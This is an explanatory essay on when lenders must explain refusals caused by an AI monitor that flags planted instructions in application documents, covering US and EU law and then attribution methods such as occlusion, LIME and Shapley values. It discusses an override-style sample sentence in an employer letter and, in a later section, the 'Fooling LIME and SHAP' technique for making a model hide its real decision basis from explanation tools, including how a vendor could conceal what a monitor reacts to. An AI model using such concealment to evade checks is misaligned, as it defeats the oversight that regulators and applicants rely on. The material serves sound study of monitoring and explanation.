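The commentary allows a lender to give "application incomplete" as its reason only when the application lacks information that the applicant can provide and the lender doesn't have enough data to decide. An application is complete once the lender has obtained everything it normally considers. Ana's application was complete, because her lender had obtained all of that information before it stopped its AI from reading it.

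The lender would do better to ask Ana for a replacement letter. Regulation B lets it send a notice of incompleteness instead of a refusal, with a deadline for supplying the missing information. The notice would at least tell her what to fix while her application was still open, though someone could object that nothing is missing here either.

A lender can't avoid the duty by telling an applicant to start again and hoping she gives up, because only an applicant who *expressly* withdraws loses the right to a notice. The duty can also arise from an inquiry, because the CFPB treats an inquiry as a refused application if the lender evaluates the person's information and tells them it wouldn't approve a loan. If a monitor cut off an online inquiry before any evaluation, this rule might not apply, and the person would then get no reasons.

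### Explaining a score is not explaining a refusal

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires lenders to disclose when they based a refusal partly on information that came from neither the applicant nor their own files. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

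Under the CFPB's commentary, disclosing these key factors does not satisfy ECOA. The factors explain the score, but the applicant is entitled to the reasons for the refusal. The two lists may overlap heavily, but if a lender refused someone with a decent score because of their income, the factors behind the score would not explain the refusal.

A monitor raises a very similar problem. The words that set off the monitor explain its score. They also explain why the lender refused Ana, but only because the lender used that score to decide her application. If the lender had instead called her because of the score and refused her after the call, the same words would still explain the score but not the reason for the refusal.

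Under the FCRA, a refused borrower's rights also depend on how the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history: if the lender got it from a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report. An applicant refused over a report bought from an outside company could therefore be owed both the company's name and the specific reason for the refusal. Ana's letter was part of her own application, so even if an outside company had built the detector, it would be harder to argue that the lender had relied on outside information about her.

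### Do the CFPB's circulars on AI still stand?

The CFPB published two circulars that applied these rules to AI. It has withdrawn both.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. A lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. The circular applied to lenders that use AI "in any aspect of their credit decisions", which is broad enough to include a monitor that can end an application.

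In an endnote, the CFPB warned that methods that explain a model's output after the fact, as occlusion and saliency do, only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models. A lender that used occlusion to write Ana's notice would have needed evidence that the method had identified the right words.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if none of those reasons specifically and accurately describes what happened. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, for example, ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be specific enough. A lender using a monitor would be more tempted to tick an inexact reason, because a standard list of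 credit problems is unlikely to include a suspicious sentence in an employer's letter.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advocates for low-income consumers. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives three general reasons. The CFPB now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms. It is cutting back enforcement, so it has less need for guidance. And it doesn't think anyone's reliance on non-binding documents justifies keeping them.

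The CFPB also says in the notice that many guidance documents went beyond the law, but its examples don't include either circular. It calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and promises further review. In the meantime, it won't rely on the documents and doesn't intend to prioritise action against firms that depart from them.

The withdrawal leaves the duty in place. Most of the 2022 circular quotes the Act, the regulation and the commentary, and the CFPB's published commentary still contains the rules on accurate reasons, combined systems and automatic denial. Lenders have lost an explicit warning about approximate explanations, but an inaccurate reason still breaks the regulation. NCLC advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The larger change may be in enforcement. According to the Federal Register notice, state authorities, the Federal Trade Commission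 and the banking regulators share much of the CFPB's work. Applicants may now depend more on them or on private lawsuits.

### What changed in 2026?

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, says the rule ends liability for practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes it lists concerns adverse action notices. KPMG (2026) describes a second rule, which narrows the data that lenders must collect on small business loans.

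The first change still matters for monitors. Suppose a detector raised more false alarms on letters translated from another language, and so stopped more applications from immigrants. Applicants could previously have argued that this broke Regulation B even if it was unintentional, though the lender could have defended it with a legitimate business justification. The amended rule no longer allows that argument. An adverse action notice is a poor substitute because it would cover only one applicant's letter, not the pattern across applicants.

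The amendments may not survive, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged all three changes in federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Other regulators took up AI in lending the following month. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used to assess borrowers can act as proxies for unfair lending, so a lender could discriminate without directly using a protected characteristic. The warning is about decision systems, but a letter from an employer is also an employment record, and a monitor that reacts to such letters could favour some groups over others even if nobody meant to use it to assess credit.

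The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk to fair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 25 November 2026). If Better Markets is right, a bank could pass an examination of its AI without anyone checking whether the reasons the bank sends to applicants are the real ones.

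## When does the law treat the monitor's verdict as the decision?

In December 2023, the CJEU rejected an argument from a company that scored borrowers and maintained that its customers made all the decisions. Ana's lender could similarly argue that its monitor decided nothing about her, because it only scored a letter and the lender's procedure determined what happened next. If EU courts accepted this, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions might not cover the one step that lost her the loan.

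### The *SCHUFA* judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, is a case from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

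According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96% and outlined its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its partners, who made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

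Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so the CJEU had to determine whether the score was a decision and had a serious enough effect on OQ. It read "decision" broadly, partly because under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and held that the result of a calculation can qualify. On the effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

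The Court also gave a practical reason, which the Wiesbaden court had raised. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so wouldn't have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Scoring can still be lawful under the ruling, because Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions authorised by national law. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores.

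### Does this apply to a monitor from a vendor?

Suppose Ana's lender rents its detector of planted instructions from a vendor. The vendor's software scores the letter, and the lender's software blocks every file that reaches the lender's threshold. The case for reliance is stronger here than in *SCHUFA*, because a score at the threshold always leads to a block. Ana could also face the same gap in explanation, because the lender knows its own threshold but may not know why a remark about a payslip scored 0.91, and the vendor could reply that it only supplies scores.

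However, the CJEU was considering a score that one *controller* passes to another. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. SCHUFA collects data from many financial firms and scores people as its own business. A vendor that only runs software on a lender's instructions is usually a *processor*, which leaves the lender responsible for the whole procedure. Ana then doesn't need to rely on the *SCHUFA* judgment. Her lender refused her automatically, so it must explain how, including the part the vendor's software played. It's hard to see why the vendor's secrecy should excuse the lender, though it may limit what the lender can tell her. The judgment would be more useful against a company that uses its own records to score applicants for fraud and supplies the scores to many lenders.

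Whether a score counts as a decision also depends on what the customer does with it. Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision at a bank that uses nothing else and one factor among several at another bank. Yet the scorer has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Vendors of monitors have the same problem. AWS, for example, leaves the threshold and the response to the firm using its checks, so one firm could end an application because of a number that another firm would ignore.

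#### Verdicts on texts and actions

The analogy is weakest where the monitor doesn't judge the person. SCHUFA's score was about OQ's ability to pay, so it was *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their finances or reliability. The 0.91 in Ana's file is a score for a sentence that her employer wrote. Recital 71 refers to a decision "evaluating personal aspects", and a lender could argue that a security check on a document doesn't evaluate any.

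The argument has some force, but Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so profiling seems to be one example rather than a condition. Courts have also applied the GDPR's rules to filters that judge texts. The social network X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur, after its software flagged one of his posts as a possible breach of its policy on child abuse. The post criticised the European Commission, according to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024). X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from users who couldn't find his account. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X, under Articles 15 and 22, to explain the automated decision-making behind the restriction, including the factors it considered.

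A court in Ghent took a similar view when Meta limited the reach of a user's posts. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court objected that no human had been involved and that the user couldn't contest the restriction.

Unlike Mekić, who wrote the post that X's filter flagged, Ana didn't write the letter. But the letter is about her job, it was in her file, and she bore the consequences. A court that looked mainly at the effect on the person would probably treat her the same way as Mekić.

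A monitor that checks actions is further removed from the decision about the person. Suppose StepSafe stopped an insurer's AI agent from paying a claim because the agent had skipped a required check. The verdict would be about the agent's conduct, and the claimant would have little to complain about if staff completed the check and paid the claim an hour later. But if nobody restarted the payment, the verdict would in practice be a denial of the claim.

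#### Procedures with several stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale examined how Article 22 applies when a firm makes a decision in stages, some automated and some manual. Several of the problems they identify also arise with monitors.

A firm can involve people in most of its decisions and still leave some applicants without any human involvement. A lender might have a loan officer decide every application that reaches the officer's desk. It could then describe its procedure as human, even though the monitor would have stopped Ana's file before the officer saw it. Regulators do act against automated checks at an early stage. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their sites.

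Binns and Veale also ask whether a decision must actually have had a significant effect or only be capable of one. Ben's score would have been too low anyway, so the lender could say that the block made no difference to him. Ben has a decent reply in *SCHUFA*, where the CJEU relied on how banks usually responded to a poor score and didn't ask whether OQ would have got her loan with a better one.

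### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts. When Uber's fraud software flagged a suspicion, a suspension followed automatically. In that respect it worked like an AI monitor, though it wasn't one in the strict sense because it watched drivers rather than another AI system.

The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, had permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, and had told drivers too little about these automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to the French regulator.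 The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL explains that the suspensions counted as automated decisions because there was a "complete absence of human intervention" and because drivers lost income while they couldn't accept rides.

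Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud when, for example, they appeared to have taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it had never permanently removed a driver without human review. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that in 2021 it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings.

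If the fine survives the appeal, the finding on temporary suspensions may matter most for lenders and insurers. The Dutch authority treated the suspension itself as a decision, even though Uber said a human reviewed cases before it permanently removed anyone for fraud. By the same reasoning, a monitor that froze a mortgage application until the buyer lost the house would have made a decision, whatever a reviewer concluded afterwards.

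A short delay to a small insurance claim might not be significant enough. Drivers lost their earnings at once, which is a much more obvious harm than waiting a week to be paid for spoiled food. But a small sum doesn't by itself make the effect insignificant, since the phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet* was worth only €10 a month.

### If the monitor is a fraud screen

The AI Act's high-risk credit category excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, so an applicant blocked by a fraud screen would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the screen's role. If a credit model had refused the same applicant, Article 86 might apply, subject to its limits and delays.

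The obvious case for the exclusion is that detailed explanations could help fraudsters avoid detection. But the exclusion also gives applicants less protection against being wrongly recorded as fraudsters, which may be more damaging than being wrongly labelled a poor credit risk. Someone mislabelled as a poor credit risk can try another lender, while a mistaken fraud record, such as one held by Cifas, can affect a person's dealings with other firms for years.

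The exclusion makes no difference to Ana. A detector of planted instructions doesn't evaluate creditworthiness, so it isn't on the list to begin with.

#### What the lender still owes

The GDPR has no matching exclusion. Under Recital 71, EU or national law may authorise automated decisions for fraud prevention, with safeguards that should include an explanation. The Uber fine partly concerned cases of suspected fraud, and the Dutch authority applied the ordinary prohibition to those cases.

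Firms have also tried to rely on secrecy. When four drivers removed for alleged fraud took Uber to court, Uber argued that telling them more would help its competitors and people trying to get round its fraud checks. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in April 2023. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court held that the exception Uber relied on covers copies of personal data but not information about automated decision-making. Uber also hadn't shown that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate. That leaves some room for a firm to withhold the details most useful to a fraudster.

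On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers had asked about its "fraud probability score", among other things. According to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*, the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Telling a driver only "you failed our fraud check" would not be enough for either purpose.

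The Dutch authority has since drafted guidance on explanations, under which a person who asks would receive the individual data used, the essential steps of the algorithm and the causal link between the data and the outcome, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*. For a fraud screen, the lender might have to say that the applicant's stated income differed from the figure in an earlier application, which triggered the screen. It might also have to say that it refuses everyone who triggers the screen, which an explanation of the alert alone would leave out.

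Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender could use Lee's distinction between intent and ability to repay to argue that its fraud screen isn't part of the creditworthiness assessment. The argument would be much less convincing if the lender fed the fraud score into its credit model. American borrowers don't face this difficulty, because a US lender that automatically refuses people over mismatched income must give the mismatch as a reason.

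### What does a referral to a human change?

The GDPR's duty to explain applies only to fully automated decisions, so an applicant whose case a human really decided could have a weaker right to an explanation under the GDPR than Ana has. A referral wouldn't remove any rights under the Directive or Article 86.

The timing of the human review also matters. A review before the refusal can make the decision a human one, but a review the applicant requests afterwards is one of the safeguards for an automated decision and doesn't change how the lender made it.

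#### Real review and token review

European regulators have long held that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", in the words of guidelines quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the draft, reviewers should consider all the relevant data, which may include facts the algorithm never received, and should be free to add factors and sometimes to contact the person affected. If they have no room to do this, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud, but a reviewer would quickly see that someone had misplaced a comma.

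The Dutch Data Protection Authority also warns that reviewers may doubt their own judgement when an algorithm gives them a precise number. A reviewer who suspects that Ana's letter is harmless has to overrule a score of 0.91, perhaps without being able to say exactly why.

The dispute between Uber and four drivers shows how much depends on evidence of human review. Uber's software flagged possible fraud, and two employees then had to agree before Uber removed the driver. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court accepted Uber's account that the employees investigated each case, and it found the human involvement meaningful. The Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the drivers. Uber hadn't shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* quotes the court, and nobody had spoken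 to those drivers. The fourth driver had been interviewed before removal, and BDK Advokati report that this was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

So having two reviewers doesn't prove much. A lender would do better to record what its reviewers read, whom they contacted and how often they released a blocked file. A low release rate could mean the monitor is accurate, but together with very short reviews it would suggest that reviewers are simply confirming the verdict. Similarly, the Court in *SCHUFA* was willing to treat a score as the decision because banks almost always followed it.

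#### A real review of the wrong thing

A reviewer can also check the alarm carefully without assessing the application. Suppose a reviewer at the lender reads Ana's letter, phones her employer, gets no answer, wrongly concludes that the sentence was planted and refuses the loan. A human has now made the decision, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply. But the reason is still the sentence in the letter, and nobody has looked at Ana's income or debts. Human review can therefore change some of her rights without changing the reason for the refusal.

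### A test for each arrangement

If no person or system assessed the individual on other grounds between the verdict and the outcome, the firm has to explain the verdict wherever the law requires an explanation. The table applies this test to the main arrangements. Its conclusions are inferences from the rulings above, and no court has ruled on most of these cases.

| What happened after the verdict | What needs explaining |
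|---|---|
| The block ended the application before any assessment (Ana) | The verdict, and the rule that turned it into a refusal |
| The same, but the applicant would have failed the credit score too (Ben) | The same, because the lender never computed the score |
| The monitor and the decision system both ran, and the lender relied on both to refuse | The verdict and the credit assessment |
| The monitor blocked only a draft of the refusal letter | The credit assessment |
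| The block froze the application or payment | The verdict, if the delay itself caused significant harm |
| A reviewer confirmed the block without really examining it | The verdict, as if there had been no review |
| A reviewer examined the alarm and upheld it | The reviewer's reasons for believing the alarm |
| A reviewer dismissed the alarm and refused the application on its merits | The reviewer's assessment of the application |

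## How do occlusion and saliency explain a verdict, and how faithful are they?

Ana's lender has to explain the monitor's verdict, but the detector returned only a number, 0.91. The lender has to work out which part of the letter produced that number, then check that its method found the right part.

### Occlusion on Ana's letter

To use occlusion, the lender removes one part of the letter, runs the detector again and subtracts:

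Occlusion score of a part = output on the full letter − output on the letter without that part

With invented outputs, the calculation looks like this:

| Part removed | Detector's output | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 | |
| "Please disregard the earlier payslip" | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Account number | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Salary line | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The payslip sentence has by far the largest score. Removing it lowers the output below the lender's threshold of 0.50, so the letter would have got through without it. Removing either of the other parts would have left the letter blocked.

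*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out that occlusion needs no access to a model's gradients. A lender that rents its detector can therefore use occlusion, as long as the vendor allows many runs on the same letter. A letter of 12 sentences would take 13 runs, one on the full letter and one with each sentence hidden in turn.

The lender also has to choose how much of the letter to remove at a time. If it removed single words, "disregard" might get most of the score, or several words might each get a little. Scores for whole sentences are probably more useful to Ana, who can ask her employer to take one out.

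### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest form of saliency is the gradient itself:

Saliency of input i = ∂(output) / ∂(input i)

In the lender's credit formula, the gradients are the fixed weights, such as −30 for each missed payment. They are the same for every applicant, so they can't show why Ben's score would be lower than Ana's. Multiplying each weight by Ben's figure for that factor gives the points he would have received for it. With text, the software computes gradients for the numbers that represent each word inside the model and combines them into one figure per word.

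Gradients describe tiny changes, and deleting a sentence is a large one. Many detectors pass their result through an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1. On the standard version of this curve, the slope at an output of s is s × (1 − s), which is 0.25 at 0.50, about 0.08 at 0.91 and about 0.01 at 0.99. So the gradients shrink as the detector becomes more certain, even for the sentence that made it certain. *Integrated gradients* is a method designed to deal with this:

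Integrated gradient of input i = (input i − baseline i) × average gradient on the straight path from the baseline to the input

The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image.

LIME, which Gajcin and colleagues applied to the question about cutting the heads off fish, makes many copies of the text with random parts missing and runs the model on each copy, without using gradients. It then fits a simple additive formula to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

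Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the parts of the letter. Imagine adding the parts to an empty letter one at a time and recording how much each part raises the output when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula as a sum over every set S of the other parts:

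Shapley value of part j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ output(S with j) − output(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts in the letter and |S| is the number in the set. The values always add up to the output on the full letter minus the output on an empty one. Calculating them exactly for 12 sentences would take 2¹² = 4,096 runs of the detector, so SHAP, the usual software, generally estimates them.

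### When the sentence appears twice

Suppose Ana's employer had put the payslip sentence in the letter and again in a postscript, and the detector had still returned 0.91. Removing either copy alone would lower the score only to 0.90, because the other copy is enough to set off the detector. Removing both would lower it to 0.22.

| Method | First copy | Second copy | Both copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
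| Occlusion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Shapley values | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.69 |

When occlusion removes one sentence at a time, each copy now scores no higher than the salary line, and the account number ranks first with 0.03. A lender that reported the top-ranked part would tell Ana that her account number was the problem. Every output in the calculation is correct, but the method never tests the change that matters, which is removing all the copies together.

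Shapley values do better here. With the rest of the letter in place, adding the first copy raises the output from 0.22 to 0.90, and adding the second raises it by only 0.01. Averaging the two increases, 0.68 and 0.01, gives each copy a value of 0.345. Both copies now rank highest, but the figure could still mislead Ana. She might expect deleting one copy to lower the output to about 0.57, when it would only fall to 0.90.

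*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a general version of this problem. Scores for single features can't represent some very simple functions, even when the input contains just one group of correlated features, but scores for groups can. To use group scores, the lender has to know which sentences belong together. It could test every pair, which takes 66 more runs for a 12-sentence letter. That would catch the postscript, but it would miss a request made in three places.

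### What counts as faithful?

Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that these aren't equivalent. Two common measures are *comprehensiveness*, the drop in the output after removing the top-ranked parts of the input, and *sufficiency*, the drop after removing everything else. A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

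Suppose the detector gives the payslip sentence a score of 0.89 when it stands alone. In the original letter, the sentence does well on both measures: removing it lowers the letter's score by 0.69 (comprehensiveness), and keeping only that sentence lowers it by 0.02 (sufficiency). In the letter with the postscript, an explanation that pointed to the first copy of the sentence would be just as faithful by sufficiency but would score only 0.01 on comprehensiveness.

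*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition with two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes the input. *Validity* requires the changed inputs to be of a kind the model was trained on. By this standard, gradients fail on agreement because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people care about larger ones. Methods that remove parts of the input fail on validity.

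Occlusion measures the effect of removing a single part, so its scores match that effect almost by definition. The more serious doubt about Ana's 0.69 is whether a letter with a part missing is a fair test of the detector.

### An early test of saliency

Much of the early evidence concerned saliency for images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer. An explanation that reflects the network should change as its weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks memorised answers unrelated to the pictures, and compared the explanations with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

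Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, barely changed when the network was randomized. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. Because the pictures outlined the object, a viewer could easily have mistaken them for an explanation.

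The case against guided backpropagation has weakened since. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task and the data. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on specially built tasks with several objects in each picture. The basic check still makes sense for a firm with access to its detector's internals. If a saliency method highlighted "disregard" just as strongly in an untrained copy of the detector, the highlight would not be evidence of what the real one had learned.

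### Why masked inputs distort the scores

A detector learns from whole texts. If the lender blanks out Ana's salary and leaves "She earns ____ a year", the detector has to score a kind of text that may not have been in its training data, and the gap itself could change the output. Suppose the output rises to 0.95. The salary would get an occlusion score of −0.04, as if it had been lowering the output, when the rise came only from the gap.

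*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. The researchers' image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on normal pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived. The first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures, so its drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels it normally relies on.

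Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test of attribution methods. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the network, and checked whether accuracy fell further than when they removed pixels at random. On three image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random, and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

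Their test has weaknesses too. If several features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until the last one is removed, which is the postscript problem again. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is, which is a reason for some caution about the two variants' success.

Deleting words from text raises the same difficulty. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that these deletions can create inputs unlike the training data, and that an explanation can score better on a faithfulness test simply because the test left more of the text in place.

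#### Fooling LIME and SHAP on purpose

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest firm could exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. In one experiment, using records of 1,000 German loan applicants, they built one classifier that used only gender and a harmless-looking one that used loan payments relative to income. They then trained a third model to recognise the altered records that LIME and SHAP generate, so that real applicants went to the sexist classifier and altered records went to the harmless one.

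LIME then ranked the payments as the most important feature for 91% of applicants, and the attack on SHAP moved gender out of first place for 85%. The system built to fool LIME still made exactly the same decisions as the sexist classifier on applicants it hadn't seen before. The version built to fool SHAP matched the classifier only 80% of the time.

A vendor could use the same trick to hide what a monitor reacts to. A detector might block letters from foreign employers but judge the altered copies LIME generates only by phrases such as "please disregard". LIME would then attribute the verdict to the phrase. Researchers have since worked on defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation produced after the fact can certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. A regulator who suspected this kind of bias would probably learn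 more by comparing false alarm rates on domestic and foreign letters.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same refused loan disagree about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusal.

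Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A lender that followed such a rule would be choosing, more or less by habit, which reason to give Ana.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. One measure of agreement that Krishna and colleagues propose is the share of top-ranked features two explanations have in common. In the letter with the postscript, occlusion ranks the account number first and Shapley values rank the copies first, so their agreement on the top part is zero. Occlusion measures what the complete letter loses when one part is removed, while Shapley values also take incomplete letters into account. The lender needs to decide which of these it wants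 to know before it looks at the results.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, if models can be complicated enough, some attribution methods can return the same scores for models that behave quite differently near the input. The 2022 result applies to methods that are both *linear* and *complete*, of which Shapley values and integrated gradients are the best known. A method is linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. It is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline.

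For example, suppose two detectors score a letter only by how much instruction-like wording it contains. Both return 0.22 for a letter with none and 0.91 for Ana's, so a complete method must attribute 0.69 to the wording in both cases. If her employer toned the wording down slightly, the first detector would return 0.40 and the second 0.95. Someone given just the 0.69 could only guess which would happen.

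The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores alone, but the lender can also run the detector on a reworded letter and see whether the verdict changes. Plain occlusion falls outside the theorem because its scores needn't sum to any particular total, but that is only a weak reason to prefer it, as the postscript shows.

### Tests on language models

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested explanations of seven language models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that an explanation ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced it with tokens from other texts, which preserves the length. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's *win rate* is the share of random selections it beats,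 so an explanation no better than chance wins about half the time.

In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78, and gives empty text 0.50. When every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" is removed, the score is 0.72, so those two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. When the other words are replaced with random tokens instead, the score is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%. The same explanation has a win rate of 92% with removal and 68% with random replacement.

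The differences in the real experiments were sometimes larger. One explanation method used *attention*, the weight a model gives each token. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The choice between deleting and replacing changed the conclusion in five of 28 such comparisons. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method did worse than random. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

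Some explanations scored well. For a Qwen model on the same task, attention won 77.3% of the time with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. For a Llama 3.1 model, gradients won 97.2% and 90.1% of the time. Gradient saliency can therefore be very faithful for one model and task and worse than chance for another, so a lender has to test the method on its own detector rather than rely on a general result.

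Basu and Chakraborty didn't test occlusion or LIME as explanation methods. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses LIME and a version of SHAP, partly because such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests and give more comprehensive explanations than attention does. That counts in their favour, but those tests usually delete words, which is also how LIME computes its scores.

Ana's letter is an easier case than most of these, because the tests on language models removed 80% of the text, while the lender removes one sentence and leaves a letter her employer could plausibly have written. The lender could also replace the payslip sentence with an ordinary one, such as "Please call me with any questions", and remove other sentences of similar length for comparison. If the output fell to around 0.2 with the replacement as well, and none of the other removals had much effect, there would be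 strong evidence that the verdict depended on the payslip sentence.

### Tests on safety monitors

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, applied LIME and SHAP to classifiers they had trained to spot unsafe prompts. They compared the words these methods highlighted with those that another language model, GPT-4o-mini, had labelled unsafe. LIME scored between 6 and 33 and SHAP between 7 and 46 on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly highlighted words. The largest version of their own monitor, LEG, which was trained to mark unsafe words, scored between 66 and 80 when the training and test prompts came from the same collection.

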